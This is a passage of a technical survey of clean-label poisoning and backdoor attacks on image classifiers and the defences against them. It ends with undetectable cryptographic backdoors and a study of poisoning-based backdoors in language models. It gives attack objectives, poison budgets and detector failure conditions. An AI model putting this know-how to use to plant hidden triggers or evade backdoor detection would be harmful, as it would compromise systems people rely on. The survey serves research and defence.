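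Geiping and colleagues (2020), in *Witches' Brew*, found a cheaper approximation called gradient matching. Training changes a network's parameters by following the gradient of the loss. The attacker computes two gradients on a surrogate:

- g(poison) is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned images with their correct labels, which the victim will follow.
- g(goal) is the gradient of the loss on the chosen photograph with the attacker's label, which the attacker would like the victim to follow.

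The attacker then adjusts the pixels of the poisoned images to minimise

mismatch = 1 − g(poison) · g(goal) / (‖g(poison)‖ × ‖g(goal)‖)

The mismatch is 0 when the gradients point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. When the mismatch is small, a training step that fits the poisoned images also moves the network towards the wrong answer on the photograph. The attacker doesn't have to simulate the victim's training, so the method can handle large datasets. According to Geiping and colleagues, the method was the first poisoning attack to change a chosen answer in modern networks trained from scratch on the full ImageNet collection.

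### Why stamping the right images fails

The obvious way to make a clean-label backdoor is to put the trigger only on images that already belong to the target class, but this hardly worked when Tsipras and colleagues tried it on CIFAR-10. In this attack, someone who wants triggered images labelled "bird" stamps a pattern on pictures of birds and leaves the labels alone. Even with 1,250 stamped images, a quarter of the target class, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one of the ten classes.

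Dirty-label poisoning works because only the trigger explains the label. A stamped cat labelled "bird" has no bird features, so the network can reduce its loss on that image only by using the trigger or memorising the image. If the stamped image is a correctly labelled bird, the network can use the bird's own features, so it gains little from also learning the trigger.

Tsipras and colleagues therefore made the birds harder to recognise before stamping them. One method used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers into a realistic image. They found the numbers that best reproduced a training image and moved them a fifth of the way towards those for an image of another class. The other method used adversarial perturbations. It changes an image x with label y to

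the x′ within distance ε of x that has the highest loss L(f(x′), y)

where f is a classifier that the attacker has trained separately. They set ε to 300, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. A CIFAR-10 image contains 3,072 colour values, so this allows a typical change of about 5 levels per value, although some can change by much more. All of the images they inspected at this setting still matched their labels.

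With adversarial perturbations and 75 poisoned images (0.15% of the training set), the attack success rate exceeded 50% for half of the classes. Dirty-label poisoning was very successful with the same number of images, so using correct labels still made the attack less effective.

Tsipras and colleagues checked their explanation by measuring the loss on the poisoned images during training. It was no higher than on clean images. When they measured it on the same images with the trigger removed, it stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them.

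Making images hard to recognise isn't enough, however. The GAN images were blurry and worked less well, perhaps because they contained few clear features of any class. A network trained on them might learn to use the trigger only when an image has few other features, and normal test photographs have many. Adversarial perturbations add features of a wrong class, so the network has to learn that the trigger overrides them. Consistent with this, a little random noise made the attack stronger and a lot made it weaker.

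The trigger in these first tests was a black-and-white square in one corner, which a reviewer might notice even if the label was right. Tsipras and colleagues made it fainter by raising or lowering pixel values by 16 levels. The attack then needed about 300 poisoned images, or 0.6% of the training set. The attacker can still use the full-strength pattern on the deployed model, as Chen and colleagues had done after poisoning the training set with faint cartoons. Whenever the faint trigger worked on more than 20% of test images, the full-strength one worked on nearly all test images.

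Data augmentation, in which the victim randomly flips and crops the training images, made a trigger in one corner almost useless. Repeating the pattern in all four corners fixed this, and the attack was then stronger with augmentation than without it.

### Keeping the trigger out of the training set

A defender can still search for a faint pattern that appears in hundreds of images. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, adapted feature collision so that the trigger never appears in the training data. The attacker picks a target label and a source class, whose images the trigger should affect. They privately paste the trigger onto source images, then alter target-class images so that their features match those of the triggered source images. These alterations change each pixel value by at most 16 levels.

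When the victim trains the last layer, the decision boundary moves to put the altered images on the target side, which puts triggered source images there too. To make the backdoor work on new images, the algorithm draws fresh source images at each step, pastes the trigger at random positions, and pairs each poisoned image with a nearby triggered one in feature space.

In the main experiments, the victim trained the last layer of AlexNet, an older image network, to distinguish two ImageNet classes. Saha and colleagues added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones in the target class. They report that a trigger covering less than 2% of the image could reduce accuracy from 98% to 40%. Because there were only two classes, the model must have assigned the target label to the other 60% of triggered images. If the source class also had 800 images, the poison made up about 6% of the whole training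 set, far more than in the CIFAR-10 attacks. The attacker also had to know the exact feature extractor, and the victim had to leave it unchanged.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, removed both requirements by replacing feature collision with gradient matching. In their version, g(goal) is the average gradient over many source-class images with the trigger pasted on and the target label attached. Matching it pushes the network towards a general rule about the trigger instead of a wrong answer on one photograph. The attack has four steps:

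1. Train a surrogate on clean data.
2. Select the target-class images with the largest gradients, because these have the most influence on training.
3. Adjust their pixels to reduce the mismatch, without exceeding the limit on changes.
4. Pause several times to retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data, then continue adjusting.

Retraining matters because the victim's network learns from poisoned data, so its gradients gradually diverge from those of a surrogate trained only on clean data. With 500 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, the success rate was 34% without selection or retraining, 59% with retraining, 63% with selection and 85% with both. Clean accuracy hardly changed, at 92.2% compared with 92.3%.

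The attack became much weaker with fewer poisoned images or smaller changes to them. At the usual limit of 16 levels, the success rate was 85% with 500 poisoned images, 72% with 250, 50% with 100 and 25% with 50. With 500 images and a limit of 8 levels, it was 37%. Results also varied greatly between pairs of classes, partly because some objects fill the whole picture and overwhelm the trigger.

These figures assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture. When Souri and colleagues made the poison with one type of network and tested it on others, the average success rate was about 30%. Using several types of network to make the poison raised this to 54%, even though none matched the victim's. On ImageNet, poisoning 0.05% of the images gave a 44% success rate against a network of known architecture. Clean accuracy was about 2 points lower than without poisoning, a larger drop than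 on CIFAR-10.

### A trigger computed from the target class

In the attacks described so far, the attacker can choose any trigger but must then work to make the network associate it with the target label. *NARCISSUS* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) computes a trigger that the network already associates with the target class. The attacker needs some images of that class and some public images for a related task, but nothing from the victim's other classes. Someone who contributes photographs of themselves to a face recognition dataset would be in this position.

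The attacker trains a surrogate on the public images and briefly fine-tunes it on the target class. The next step is to find the pattern δ that minimises

the sum of L(f(x + δ), target label) over the attacker's target-class images x

where f is the surrogate and δ changes no pixel value by more than 16 levels. Adding this pattern to a bird makes the surrogate even more confident that it is a bird. Zeng and colleagues describe it as pointing towards the inside of the class. The pattern should therefore depend less on which other classes the victim uses, or on exactly where the victim's network draws its boundaries. The attacker adds the pattern to a few target-class images for training, and later adds it to test images at three times the strength.

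The attack needed very little poison:

| Training set | Poisoned images | Success rate | Clean accuracy, poisoned (unpoisoned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 25 of 50,000 (0.05%) | 97.4% | 95.2% (95.6%) |
| PubFig, faces of 83 public figures | 3 of 12,454 (0.024%) | 99.9% | 93.3% (93.6%) |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 200 classes | 50 of 100,000 (0.05%) | 85.8% | 64.7% (64.8%) |

These success rates cover images from every other class, whereas Hidden Trigger and Sleeper Agent target one source class at a time. The attack also worked when the surrogate and the victim had different architectures, with success rates from 82% to 100% across nine combinations on CIFAR-10. But Zeng and colleagues used only one target class for each dataset (birds, Miley Cyrus and bullfrogs), and some other classes may be harder to attack. Souri and colleagues averaged over random pairs of classes.

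The attacker cannot freely choose the trigger. An optimisation produces the pattern, which covers the whole image, so a yellow sticker or a pair of glasses would not work. The trigger is closer to a universal adversarial pattern, which works on an unpoisoned network. However, Zeng and colleagues report that an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 network gave the target label only 0.44% of the time. If that figure refers to the same pattern, almost all of the effect came from the 25 poisoned images.

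### Testing the attacks under the same conditions

The table compares the main attacks. The figures for the polytope attacks and gradient matching come from the tests by Schwarzschild and colleagues, and the other figures come from the papers that proposed the attacks. "Limit" is the largest permitted change to a pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | Type | Poisoned images | Limit | What the attacker knows | Success rate |
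|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, last layer retrained | Single-input | 1 of 1,801 (0.06%) | 2 | Exact feature extractor | 100% |
| Feature collision, all layers retrained | Single-input | 50 in about 50,000 (0.1%) | None, plus a 30% watermark | Exact starting network | About 60% |
| Convex Polytope, last layer retrained | Single-input | 5 of 500 (1%) | 25.5 | Exact feature extractor | 88% |
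| Bullseye Polytope, last layer retrained | Single-input | 25 of 2,500 (1%) | 8 | Exact feature extractor | 85% |
| Gradient matching, from scratch | Single-input | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 8 | Architecture | 45% |
| Label-consistent, from scratch | Backdoor | 75 of 50,000 (0.15%) | About 5 on average, plus a visible trigger | Architecture, training method and similar data | Over 50% for half of the classes |
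| Hidden Trigger, last layer retrained | Backdoor | 100 of about 1,700 (6%) | 16 | Exact feature extractor | About 60%, one source class |
| Sleeper Agent, from scratch | Backdoor | 500 of 50,000 (1%) | 16 | Architecture and training data | 85%, one source class |
| Narcissus, from scratch | Backdoor | 25 of 50,000 (0.05%) | 16 in training, 48 in use | Target-class images and related public images | 97% |

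So many conditions differ between the rows that the last column can't rank the attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues addressed this problem for the attacks that existed by 2020. They reproduced four of them in conditions close to the original ones, then changed one part of the set-up at a time and ran 100 trials of each version. The success rates, in per cent, were:

| Change to the set-up | Feature collision | Convex Polytope | Label-consistent | Hidden Trigger |
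|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92 | 88 | 86 | 69 |
| Standard training with augmentation | 51 | 12 | 1 | 11 |
| Victim uses ResNet-18, a common modern network | 4 | 88 | 80 | 18 |
| Limit of 8 levels | 7 | 80 | 10 | 59 |
| Pretraining on a different dataset | 16 | 100 | 2 | 25 |

Feature collision and the label-consistent attack each failed almost completely under at least one of these changes, while success rates fell as low as 12% for Convex Polytope and 11% for Hidden Trigger. Standard training with random flips and crops, which ordinary developers use to improve accuracy rather than security, reduced all four success rates. For Convex Polytope in this test, the paper's main text reports 19% and its appendix reports 12%.

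Schwarzschild and colleagues partly blame the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. They write that networks are much harder to poison with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) than with Adam, a popular alternative. With augmentation in both cases, switching from Adam to SGD reduced Convex Polytope's success rate from 37% to 12%. But the same switch raised feature collision's rate from 42% to 51%, so its drop from 92% must be due to augmentation or the rescaling of pixel values.

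The 1% for the label-consistent attack is also weaker evidence against it than it seems, because the test used a trigger in only one corner. Tsipras and colleagues had already found that augmentation defeats this version, but that a trigger in all four corners still works.

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set common rules for future tests. The attacker can change pixel values by at most 8 levels, the classes are chosen at random, and the victim trains with data augmentation. When the victim trains from scratch on CIFAR-10, the attacker can poison 500 images. Under these rules, feature collision, both polytope attacks and the two older backdoors each succeeded less than 3% of the time on average. Gradient matching averaged 26%. It succeeded 45% of the time against the architecture used to make the poison, and 25% and 8% of the time against two others.

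The ranking changed on Tiny-ImageNet, where the attacker could poison 250 images and knew the architecture. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 44% of trials and gradient matching in 32%, while the two older backdoors never succeeded. With only 25 trials per attack, the difference between 44% and 32% could easily be chance.

Bullseye Polytope also had high success rates when the victim kept a feature extractor that the attacker knew, at 85% on CIFAR-10 and 100% on Tiny-ImageNet. Against unfamiliar extractors, its success rates were only 8.5% and 10.5%, which is disappointing for a method intended to transfer between networks, but the benchmark gave the attacker only one surrogate. In a separate test with 250 poisoned images out of 2,500, using several surrogates raised feature collision's success rate against unfamiliar networks from 17% to 69%.

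Sleeper Agent and Narcissus came after the benchmark, and both papers reran the older backdoors for comparison. In the Sleeper Agent paper, Souri and colleagues kept the benchmark's 500 poisoned images but doubled the limit to 16 levels. Hidden Trigger and the label-consistent attack still averaged only about 4%, compared with 80% for Sleeper Agent. At 8 levels, which is closer to the benchmark's conditions, Sleeper Agent reached 37%, a large improvement on the older backdoors but less than half of the 80% headline figure.

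Zeng and colleagues kept the limit at 16 levels and allowed only 25 poisoned images. Sleeper Agent then had a success rate of 6%, Hidden Trigger 5% and the label-consistent attack 3%, even though their attackers knew more than the Narcissus attacker did. Narcissus, with correct labels, also beat a dirty-label attack in the style of *BadNets*, which reached 88%. It still succeeded about 31% of the time when the poison changed pixel values by at most 2 levels.

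Most clean-label attacks put all their poison in one class, so the overall poisoning rate understates the share of that class an attacker must supply. In CIFAR-10, Sleeper Agent's 500 images are 10% of the target class, and Narcissus's 25 are 0.5%. To estimate how much an attacker could supply, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten class names and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The highest count was 14, for dogs, and no other class reached 10. An attacker would therefore need to be among the largest sources for a class to supply Sleeper Agent's 10%, while a single image in the first 100 results would exceed the share Narcissus needed.

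## 2018 to 2026: finding and removing backdoors in image classifiers

A reviewer who checks labels can find a stop sign labelled "speed limit", but will miss the poisoned images in a Narcissus attack because their labels are correct. Most defences therefore examine how a trained network processes images. The choice of defence depends on what the defender has access to. A company that gathered its own data can search the training set, while one that bought a finished model has only the model and some clean images. A company that has already deployed a model can check inputs as they arrive. Researchers have adapted several of these ideas to text.

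### Looking for outliers in the training data

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, search the training set for poison with the mathematics behind PCA:

1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. For each label, compute the features of every image with that label and subtract their average.
3. Find the direction in which these features vary most.
4. Score each image by the square of its position along that direction.
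5. Remove the highest-scoring images under each label and retrain from scratch. The number removed is 1.5 times the largest poison count the defender considers possible.

Suppose a share ε of the images under one label is poisoned, and the average features of the poisoned and clean images are a distance d apart. The poison then adds this much variance along the line between the two averages:

added variance = ε × (1 − ε) × d²

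With 10% poison and a distance of 10, the added variance is 9. If the features otherwise have a variance of 1 in every direction, the direction of greatest variance runs from the clean examples toward the poisoned ones. Chaff tilted the traffic monitor's main component in the same way, but here the effect helps the defender.

The method assumes that the two averages are far apart compared with the spread of the features. Tran and colleagues proved that it works if

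d² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. At 10% poison, the averages must be about 7.7σ apart, and at 1% about 24.5σ. The method can succeed at smaller distances, but the formula shows why a small amount of poison is harder to find. Raw pixels vary too much for the poison to stand out, so the defender needs features from a network that has already learned the trigger.

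Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 by adding 250 or 500 mislabelled images to a class of 5,000. The triggers were single pixels or small X and L shapes. One removal step usually left between zero and ten poisoned images. In every run they reported for their main network, the share of triggered images that received the target label after retraining was within 1.5 percentage points of the share for a network trained on clean data.

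The worst run used a single grey pixel on aeroplanes labelled "bird". The defence missed 57 of the 250 poisoned images, but the retrained network labelled only 2.0% of triggered aeroplanes as birds, compared with 1.2% for a clean network. With 500 poisoned images and the same trigger, the defence missed only seven. Adding more poisoned images to strengthen a backdoor can therefore make them easier to find.

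The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, and a higher limit means discarding more clean ones. With a limit of 250, the algorithm removes 375 images from each of the ten classes, or 3,750 in total, and at least 3,500 of them are clean. Losing these images had no visible effect on clean accuracy in these tests.

Spectral signatures failed against the Hidden Trigger attack, whose poisoned images have correct labels and contain no visible trigger. Saha and colleagues applied the defence to the class that contained the 100 poisoned images and set it to select 135 suspects. It selected none of the poisoned images for most pairs of classes, and almost half in its best case. They attribute this to how little the features of the poisoned images differed from those of clean images in the same class.

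### Two clusters under one label

Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), a different team from the one that used glasses as a trigger, use the same kind of features in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* but divide them into clusters. A network may give a stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign the same label for different reasons, and the method assumes that the difference shows in the network's last hidden layer.

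The defender trains a network on the suspect data, collects the last hidden layer's output for every training image, and compresses each output to ten numbers. The k-means algorithm then splits the images under each label into two clusters. It always produces two, even when there is no poison, so the defender has to decide whether one of them is suspicious.

The most reliable test was to retrain the network without one cluster of images, then have the new network classify that cluster. It mostly gave clean images the labels they already had, but classified poisoned images mostly as what they really showed, such as stop signs. A quicker test compared cluster sizes. In the handwritten digits, clean classes split fairly evenly, 70 to 30 at worst, while a class with 15% poisoned images split 85 to 15.

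With 10% poison, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues separated poisoned digits from clean ones with 99.97% accuracy by clustering the network's activations, compared with 58.6% by clustering the raw pixels. The method made no errors on traffic signs with 15% or 33% of one class poisoned. It also worked on mixed classes, such as one combining 7s, 8s and 9s.

Once the defender has found the poisoned examples, repairing the network takes fairly little training. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues gave the poisoned digits their true labels and continued training on them for 14 passes, whereas training from scratch took 80. On a test set of clean and triggered digits, the error for each class was between 31% and 35% before the repair and at most 1.6% afterward.

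These tests used a lot of poisoned data. The traffic-sign backdoor did not work when 10% or less of the target class was poisoned, so the method was never tested on a small cluster there. Narcissus poisons 0.5% of a class, and with so few images k-means would probably divide the class by some natural difference rather than separate out the poison. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) also reports that features do not separate well when the trigger is subtle, such as a single pixel on CIFAR-10.

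### Searching a finished model for its trigger

Someone who downloads a model usually can't inspect its training data, so in *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues search for the trigger instead. They reason that getting a model to identify every photograph in a collection as one particular person normally requires large changes to the photographs, but a small patch is enough if the model has a backdoor for that person.

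For each label, the algorithm looks for a pattern and a mask. The mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which controls how much of the pattern replaces the image:

new pixel = (1 − m) × image pixel + m × pattern pixel

It then minimises

(average loss when every altered image should receive the label) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The second term favours small patches. The algorithm adjusts λ as it runs so that the patch still changes the answer on more than 99% of clean images. This produces one candidate trigger per label, and the defender checks whether any of them is unusually small:

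anomaly index = |patch size − median size| / (1.4826 × median distance from the median)

ANTIDOTE used almost the same median-based measure of spread to protect the traffic monitor. Wang and colleagues treat a label as infected if its patch is smaller than the median and its index exceeds 2. Suppose a model has seven labels and the patches have sizes 12, 80, 90, 100, 110, 120 and 130. The median is 100, and the median distance from it is 20. The smallest patch has an index of 88/29.7, or about 3, so its label is treated as infected. The patch of size 80 has an index of 0.7, so its label is not.

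They tested six models with backdoors. In four, the trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image, and 10% to 20% of the training data was poisoned. The other two were face recognition models that Liu, Ma and colleagues had altered after training. The index was above 3 for all six infected models and below 2 for all the clean versions. But the method also wrongly flagged 23 of 1,283 labels in one face model and one label in another.

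The recovered patch was often close to the attacker's trigger. On handwritten digits, it was in the same corner as the real trigger and had a size of 12, compared with 16. In the two altered face models, the recovered patches looked different from the original triggers, appeared elsewhere in the image and were much smaller, at 311 and 574 instead of about 3,500. They still activated the backdoors, so a model may respond to many triggers besides the one its attacker chose.

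Wang and colleagues used the recovered patch to remove the backdoor. They took a tenth of the clean training data, or all of it for the smallest dataset, and pasted the patch onto a fifth of those images without changing their labels. They then trained the model for one pass over this mixture. The table compares the original trigger's attack success rates, in per cent, after this repair and after the same training on clean images alone.

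| Model | Before repair | After training on clean images only | After training with the recovered patch | Clean accuracy before and after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.9 | 93.4 | 0.6 | 98.5, 97.7 |
| German traffic signs | 97.4 | 95.7 | 0.1 | 96.5, 92.9 |
| YouTube faces | 97.2 | 95.1 | 6.7 | 97.5, 97.9 |
| Faces of public figures | 97.0 | 93.3 | 6.1 | 95.7, 97.4 |
| Altered face model, square trigger | 99.9 | 10.9 | 3.7 | 70.8, 79.2 |
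| Altered face model, watermark trigger | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 71.4, 78.8 |

The search is slow when there are many labels. It took 5.2 hours for the 1,283 labels in the YouTube face model, and Wang and colleagues estimated up to 17 days for the largest models. Stopping early on unpromising labels cut the 5.2 hours to 1.3.

Neural Cleanse assumes that the trigger is small and works on images of every class, and that the attacker has infected only a few labels. In Wang and colleagues' own tests on traffic signs, the index fell below 2 once the trigger grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels (about 19% of the image) or once more than eight of the 43 labels were infected. If a trigger works on only one class, the defender has to search every pair of classes, which multiplies the computation by the number of labels.

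The basic search also requires a collection of clean images and a good balance between its two terms. *Single Image Backdoor Inversion via Robust Smoothed Classifiers* (Sun and Kolter, 2023) reduced both requirements. The method adds random noise to many copies of one clean image, averages the model's answers, and follows the gradient of that average towards each label. Only patterns computed for the infected label work well on other images. The recovered patterns worked almost every time on backdoored ImageNet classifiers, but Sun and Kolter considered only patch triggers. Photo filters and slight distortions of the whole image can also act as triggers, and a search for a small patch isn't designed to find them.

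### Removing idle neurons

The traffic-sign networks in *BadNets* contained neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tried to disable backdoors by removing such neurons. The defender runs clean images through the network, records the average activity of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, and removes the least active ones first. Removal stops when accuracy on clean images falls too far. The defender then fine-tunes the remaining network by training it a little more on clean data.

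Fine-tuning alone often leaves the backdoor in place, because training on clean images doesn't change the weights of neurons that those images don't activate. Pruning removes those neurons, and fine-tuning then restores the accuracy lost through pruning. The table shows attack success rates in per cent. The second network classified spoken digits from images of their sound frequencies.

| Network | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Fine-pruning | Clean accuracy before and after fine-pruning |
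|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces with sunglasses | 100 | 0 | 0 | 97.8, 97.8 |
| Spoken digits | 77.0 | 43.5 | 2.0 | 99.0, 98.8 |
| US traffic signs | 99.1 | 92.1 | 28.8 | 84.9, 87.3 |

Any wrong answer counted as a success for the traffic-sign attack, which makes it harder to stop. Its success rate is the relative loss of accuracy when the trigger is present, so the 28.8% isn't directly comparable with the other rows.

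Pruning assumes that the backdoor's neurons are inactive on clean images, but an attacker who controls training can break this assumption. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg built backdoored networks that resisted pruning alone. Pruning followed by fine-tuning (fine-pruning) still reduced the attack's success rate to 0% on faces and spoken digits and to 36.6% on traffic signs, though they gave no guarantee against a better-prepared attacker. Wang and colleagues found that fine-pruning quickly reduced their German traffic-sign model's accuracy on clean images.

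The two papers report different results for fine-tuning on clean images. In tests by Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, it completely removed the sunglasses backdoor from a face recognition network. In the Neural Cleanse tests, the attack still succeeded 95% of the time after fine-tuning on the same type of network, trained on faces from the same collection. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues trained until the network stopped improving, whereas Wang and colleagues made only one pass over a tenth of the data.

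Truong, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks on Image Classifiers*, tested fine-tuning on three architectures. They poisoned 10% of one class, which was about 2% of the whole set for a dataset of five kinds of flower. Several of the resulting backdoors succeeded on little more than 60% of triggered images. Fine-tuning on a clean set a quarter as large as the poisoned one removed most of the backdoor without reducing accuracy. With a black square as the trigger, however, the attack on NasNet still succeeded almost 20% of the time, and a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't measure this remaining success rate.

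### Checking images as they arrive

STRIP, which Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed in 2019, tests each incoming image without changing the model. It blends the image with many different clean ones and records the model's prediction for each blend. An ordinary stop sign blended with other signs is hard to recognize, so the model spreads its confidence over several labels. A strong trigger remains visible after blending, so the model still predicts the target label with high confidence.

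For each blend, STRIP measures how uncertain the answer is by its entropy. If the model gives the labels probabilities p₁ to p_k, the entropy is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + … + p_k log₂ p_k)

A prediction that gives ten labels equal probability has an entropy of 3.3, while one that gives 99% to a single label and divides the rest among the others has an entropy of about 0.1. STRIP averages the entropy over the blends and rejects the image if the average falls below a threshold. The defender sets this threshold in advance on clean images, so the method needs neither the training data nor the model's parameters.

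On handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and German traffic signs, Gao and colleagues set the threshold to reject 1% of clean images, and less than 1% of triggered images got past it. The method assumes that the trigger overrides everything else in the image. It can miss triggers that work only on images of one class, as Gao and colleagues acknowledged. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks* describes such triggers as generally stealthier than those that work on every class.

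### A guarantee from voting

All of these defences could fail against an attack that nobody has tried yet. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) offers a guarantee that holds for any poisoned samples, up to a certain number. The defender divides the training set into separate parts using a hash, a fixed calculation on each sample, so adding a sample can't move the others. The defender then trains one network on each part, and the networks vote on how to classify an image.

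An added sample enters only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose 150 networks vote "stop" and 90 vote "speed limit". One poisoned sample can at most turn a "stop" vote into a "speed limit" vote, which reduces the lead of 60 by 2. After 29 samples, "stop" still leads by 121 to 119, and the thirtieth ties the vote at 120. The vote therefore withstands 30 poisoned samples if ties go to "stop", and 29 otherwise. Changing an existing sample can affect two networks, because the hash may send the altered version to a different part.

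The guarantee applies to each input separately, including a photograph of a stop sign with a sticker on it. If the networks vote 150 to 90 on that photograph, an attacker who added fewer than 30 samples can't have changed the outcome. The outcome may still be wrong, because a sticker that covers the word "STOP" might mislead even networks trained on entirely clean data.

The main drawback is lower accuracy, because each network sees only a small part of the data. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi trained 50 networks on about 1,000 images each. Together the networks classified about 70% of clean test images correctly, whereas a network trained on the full set typically exceeds 90%. The method guaranteed a correct answer for half of the test images even if an attacker added nine images to the training data. On handwritten digits, which a network can learn from very few examples, the guarantee for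 half of the test images held for over 500 added images.

Nine is fewer than the 25 images Narcissus needed and far fewer than Sleeper Agent's 500, so the guarantee doesn't cover those attacks. They might still fail against the vote, because each network would train on only a few of the poisoned images. The Lethal Dose Conjecture implies that such voting schemes are nearly optimal when the separate networks learn efficiently.

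### Testing defences under the same conditions

Researchers usually test a defence on attacks, models and poisoning rates they have chosen themselves. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2022) built BackdoorBench to run many attacks against many defences with shared code. The first version combined eight attacks with nine defences, using five poisoning rates, five architectures and four datasets, for 8,000 tests. By 2024 they had expanded it to 20 attacks and 32 defences. A higher poisoning rate did not always make an attack more successful after a defence was applied, which agrees with the results for spectral signatures on the grey pixel.

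TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence research agency IARPA, tests methods for detecting backdoors in trained models. NIST runs the evaluation. A competing team receives a model and a few clean examples, and its software must estimate the probability that the model has a backdoor. The early rounds covered image classifiers, and later ones covered other systems, including language models. Sun and Kolter describe a coloured polygon as a typical trigger in this benchmark, which also uses photo filters as triggers.

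The score is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability that the detector assigned to the correct answer. A detector that always returns 50% scores 0.69. The programme's goal was half that, or 0.35, which is the score of a detector that assigns the correct answer a probability of 71% every time. A detector that met the goal would be much better than guessing, but a buyer deciding whether to install a particular model would want more certainty.

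### Can anyone tell a trigger from a natural feature?

Suppose a training set contains 300 images of speed-limit signs with a yellow square in the corner. An attacker may have added them, or a city may put yellow squares on its speed-limit signs. If the images are the same in both cases, no algorithm that sees only the training set can tell which happened. Kearns and Li's limit on learning rested on a similar argument, in which two different rules could produce the same data.

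Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that a trigger is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature unless the defender assumes something about the structure of the data. Every working defence therefore relies on such an assumption, often an unstated one. For example, spectral signatures rely on poisoned images being outliers in feature space, and Neural Cleanse relies on the trigger being unusually small.

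Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. They measure a feature's strength by how much adding training images with that feature changes the model's outputs on images that have it. From this they derive a detection method with a mathematical guarantee that holds only if the assumption is true. The assumption could fail if the backdoor is weak and the dataset has a very strong natural feature, such as a photographer's watermark on every picture of a horse.

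Models trained without poison provide some evidence that the problem is also practical. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) searched such models for patterns that behave like triggers and tested whether activation clustering could detect images containing them. The test scored how clearly each set of images divided into two groups. Scores for clean sets overlapped with scores for sets that included the patterns, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than those sets. No attacker had planted the patterns, so the method hadn't missed any poison, but anyone who exploited one would cause the same wrong answers as a planted backdoor.

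### Backdoors that cryptography hides

Khaddaj and colleagues' argument concerns the training data. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) consider a contractor who controls training and hands over a finished model. Their two backdoor constructions both rely on standard cryptographic assumptions.

One backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the public key can check. The contractor builds this check into the model. An input with a valid signature activates the backdoor, and all other inputs receive the normal answer. Someone who can only query the model can't feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the version without the backdoor, but someone who can read the parameters might notice the added check.

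The other construction hides the backdoor from a customer who sees all the parameters and training data. It works for simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The contractor follows the training procedure but chooses those numbers in a special way, and no efficient test can distinguish them from ordinary random ones. Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove this for deep image classifiers trained in the usual way.

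An insider who can only add photographs cannot use either construction, because both require control over the model or its random numbers. A defender may still be able to remove an undetectable backdoor, because they can retrain or modify a model without knowing whether it contains one. Goldwasser and colleagues later studied defences of this kind.

### Learning the rule from labelled triggers

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, asks whether an attacker could hide a backdoor equally well by poisoning alone. The paper treats a trigger as a rule V, where V(x) is 1 if the input x should activate the backdoor and 0 otherwise. A rule could be as simple as "contains a yellow square" or as complicated as a signature check. The main result is that a defender can reconstruct any rule that an attacker can plant through the labels of poisoned data. It relies on several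 assumptions:

- The rule affects training only through the labels. The attacker draws the poisoned inputs from the same distribution as the inputs that will later test the backdoor.
- The model evaluates the rule by itself, without calling an outside service.
- The defender can read the model's parameters and everything fed into it, and knows the training procedure apart from the secret rule.
- The defender has at least as many examples as the attacker used, drawn from the same distribution, and each one is already labelled as triggered or not.

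The proof is short. The defender trains a second model on these labelled examples with the attacker's own procedure, and then checks whether its backdoor fires on a new input. If the procedure reliably gives the attacker a model that misses a share ε₁ of triggered inputs and wrongly fires on a share ε₀ of the others, it also gives the defender one, so

error of the reconstructed rule ≤ the larger of ε₁ and ε₀

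If nobody can learn the rule efficiently from examples, the attacker's training can't learn it either, and the backdoor doesn't work. Kaneko also gives a general limit on the number of examples a defender needs. That limit also assumes that the defender's type of network can represent the rule and that an efficient method can train the network.

The experiments used four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, not image classifiers. In one test, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under a simple rule, the backdoor fired if the number in one secret position was at least 512. After training on 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models followed this rule with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions reached 85% to 93%. Under a complicated rule, which combined all 16 numbers using secret weights, both were about 50% accurate, no better than chance.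 The attacker's models had largely memorised their training examples without learning the rule.

That result supports the theory, although lists of 16 numbers are too short for real cryptographic security. The complicated rule is hard for the usual training methods, which is a weaker condition than being hard for every efficient algorithm.

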